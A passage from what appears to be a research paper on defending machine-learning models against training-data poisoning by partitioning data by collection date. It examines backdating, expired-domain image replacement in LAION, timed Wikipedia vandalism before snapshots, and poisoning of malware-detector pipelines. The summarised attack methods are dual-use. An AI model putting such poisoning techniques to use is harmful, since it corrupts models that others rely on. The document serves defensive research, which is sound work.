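The third option is the date the collector first saw the content. An outsider can't make this date earlier than the content itself, so the guarantee against late attacks holds in full. But the date can be too late. If the crawler may take up to $d$ months to find a new page, an attack lasting $\tau$ months can produce first-seen dates spread over $\tau+d$ months. The defender then has to subtract $d$ from the certificate against short attacks, so a certificate of eight months drops to six if the crawler can be two months late.

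| Date | Who sets it | How new content could get an old date | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the publisher | whoever runs the site | the owner prints a false date, or changes the page and leaves the date alone | often wrong even without an attack |
| Platform's upload date | the platform | a user edits an old item that keeps its date | the defender must trust every platform |
| First seen by the collector | the collector | someone tampers with the collector's records | no history from before collection began |

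A defender who starts recording first-seen dates today needs two years to fill 24 monthly periods. Old crawls that someone else saved at the time can supply the missing history, if the defender trusts whoever kept them. El Lahib and colleagues recommend frozen, time-stamped snapshots for evaluating forecasters but did not test this approach.

### New content behind old addresses

Many large image data sets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that someone could buy expired web domains from these lists and serve different images from them. $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The researchers looked for signs that anyone had done this and found none.

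The captions stay fixed in the list, but this gives little protection. In a local simulation, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 of LAION-400M's images and trained a model on the altered dataset. The attack changed the model's classification of a chosen image 60% of the time.

Suppose a defender downloads the images on such a list in 2026 and divides them by the date each address entered the list. An attacker who bought domains last week can place images in every period those domains cover. The attack is a week old, but its images may have dates from several years, so the temporal certificate is meaningless.

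A collection date can be trusted for an image's content if a hash shows that the image hasn't changed since it was listed. The maintainer stores a cryptographic hash of each image when listing it, and the downloader discards any image whose hash no longer matches. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, those of six data sets, including LAION-400M, began publishing such hashes, and the most widely used download tool gained an option to check the hashes. Three large data sets released after their paper first appeared still had none when Carlini and colleagues revised it.

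Checking hashes discards a lot of legitimate data. Of the 3.3 million images in one data set from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Resizing or re-encoding an image changes its hash. Perceptual hashes tolerate such changes, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image whose perceptual hash matches the original's.

Hashes also don't stop removals. An attacker who buys an old domain can change its images so that the downloader discards them. Because the discarded images have old dates, the temporal proof doesn't strictly hold here either. Still, an attacker who can only delete images from a few domains probably does much less damage than one who can replace them. Maintainers could solve both problems by distributing a copy of the images saved at the time of listing, but storage costs, privacy and copyright often prevent this.

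Even a published list can change. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that LAION-5B went offline in December 2023, after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it, and returned in August 2024 without the links to the detected material. A defender who deletes old items has to retrain the models that used them. If an attacker can trigger deletions with false complaints, those deletions count as removals of items with old dates.

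### Edits just before a snapshot

Wikipedia publishes copies of the whole encyclopedia on a fixed schedule. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but a copy made before the reversion keeps the bad text. Without making any edits themselves, Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have reached 6.5% of English articles in one copy, ignoring obstacles such as account blocks.

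These edits take about a day, and the temporal guarantee covers such short attacks. If the defender trains one model on each monthly snapshot, the poisoned snapshot affects only one of the 24 votes, however many articles the attacker altered. This protection depends on moderators removing the edits quickly, because an edit that survives nine months appears in nine snapshots and may change nine votes.

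If the defender works from a single recent snapshot and dates each article by its creation, later vandalism of an article created in 2008 ends up in the 2008 partition. Dating articles by their latest edit avoids this, but an attacker can then move an article last edited in January from the January partition to the June one by editing it in June. Training each model on a snapshot saved in its own period avoids both problems.

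Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia could also keep more vandalism out of its snapshots by copying articles in random order, or by holding each snapshot back while trusted moderators' corrections are added. They estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. This would help a defender with any partition rule, but it wouldn't catch changes that look valid to a human reader.

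### What one backdated item does

In the earlier example with $n=1$, 24 monthly models vote 20 to 4 for "safe" and withstand any attack lasting up to eight months. But if an attacker can put any date on an item, they can post nine items in one afternoon, each dated to a different month whose model votes "safe". If each item flips its model, "spam" wins 13 to 11.

A single backdated item invalidates the temporal proof, because it can enter the training data of a model that the proof assumes is clean. The count certificate makes no assumption about dates, so it still covers any eight items with $n=1$, or any two with $n=3$.

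The defender can also allow for a few forged dates alongside an ordinary attack. If the attack has a duration of $\tau$ periods and includes $m$ additional items with forged dates, the prediction is safe as long as

$$(\tau+n-1)+n\,m\ \le\ \bar\rho(x)$$

where $\bar\rho(x)$ is the usual limit on changed votes, eight in the example. With $n=1$, the vote therefore withstands five fully poisoned months plus three backdated items. With $n=3$, it withstands three months plus one backdated item.

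If each model trains on all the data collected up to its own cutoff date, a single item dated before the earliest cutoff can change every vote.

A defender can avoid most backdating problems by training each model when its period ends and not retraining it later. An item that arrives in June 2026 with a 2024 date comes too late to affect the 2024 models. Temporal aggregation normally works this way, so backdating is mainly a danger for defenders who build all 24 models at once from an archive, or who rebuild the old ones after changing $n$. Those defenders need to know what the data looked like when each period ended.

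### Malware detectors that keep learning

Security companies continuously collect data and retrain models. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) cites an estimate of 560,000 new malware samples a day, or about 17 million a month. Splitting the data by collection time could confine all of a month's samples to one vote.

The simulated pipeline passes new files through a filter of three models before adding them to the training set. One model examines the distribution of bytes, another the text and libraries in the file, and the third its structure. If the models disagree, the pipeline holds the file back for further analysis. The filter stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered malware and kept 84.5% of the clean files. Without the filter, the share of malware that the detector caught fell from 94.7% to 86.0% when 2.85% of the training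 set was malware disguised with a few harmless-looking additions and labelled as benign. With correct labels, the detector's performance stayed stable.

Malware data sets already use dates that the attacker does not write. A Windows program contains a timestamp that its author can set freely, and Dolejš and colleagues replaced such timestamps with zeros. BODMAS, a standard data set of Windows malware, records when each sample first appeared, according to *Trident* (2026). *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) runs its tests on Hypercube, which dates 224,965 Android apps by when they were uploaded to Google Play.

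Labels also need dates, because Hypercube labels an app by the number of antivirus programs that flag it, and those programs may later change their verdicts. An app uploaded in 2022 with a label from 2024 brings information from 2024 into the 2022 partition. The safe date for a labelled item is the later of its upload date and its label date.

The way a pipeline selects its training data can also spread poison from one period to the next. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) study a defender who can't inspect every new file. A second model, the drift detector, selects the files that differ most from the earlier training data, typically 500. People check these files before the defender adds them to the training set. The new files come from platforms where anyone, including the attacker, can upload.

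If a time split used this pipeline, poison from March could alter the drift detector, which would then choose different files in every later month. This could change every later model, so the certificate against short attacks would fail. The certificate against late attacks would still hold, because poison can't affect models trained on earlier months. To keep both certificates, the defender could select files by a content hash, or use a drift detector trained on old, trusted data and never updated.

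If the defender updates a filter and applies it again to old data, recent poison may cause it to delete clean files from old periods. The defender can avoid this by filtering each file once, on arrival, and keeping the decision.

### Attackers who poison for years

The temporal guarantee covers an attack only if it ends or began recently. Many attackers have no reason to stop. *Trident* notes that malware authors often upload early versions of their programs to public scanning services and keep changing the code until no scanner flags it. Someone who has run a website for ten years can post poison there in every period without taking over anyone else's site. Another attacker might make small edits over several years, each of which looks reasonable to a moderator.

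Changing the length of the periods doesn't solve this. When $n=1$, a unanimous vote among $k$ models withstands an attack on at most $k/2$ periods, so the models must cover at least twice the length of the attack. A three-year attack can overlap 37 calendar months, which requires 74 monthly models covering just over six years. With yearly periods, it can overlap four calendar years, which requires eight models. In both cases, the vote includes models trained on data six to eight years old.

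Malware changes too fast for models trained on data several years old to be much use. Herzog and colleagues tested Android detectors over 30 months, including a setting in which the detectors keep learning while under attack. A defense would need at least 60 monthly models, or five years of history, to withstand an attack throughout those 30 months. In their data, 85% of the distinct features in the test period, such as web addresses and component names, never occur in the first year.

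Their own detector is designed so that adding features to an app can never lower its malware score, and none of the five kinds of attack they tried evaded it. This property holds however long the attacker persists, but only for additions to the app being classified. Poisoned training data could still produce a detector that gives some malware a low score from the start.

Only the count certificate still holds against a patient attacker who poisons the training data. Dolejš and colleagues tested a single round of poisoning and left attacks over many rounds to future work, so their results don't show how much poison it would take to make each monthly model fail.

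The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who can alter the defender's records, because they can rewrite old data and its dates together. Carlini and colleagues propose public logs of data sets, similar to the logs that browsers use to detect fraudulent website certificates. If the defender publishes the hash of each month's data when the month ends, anyone can later check that the data has not changed since. This check can't detect data that was already poisoned when it arrived.
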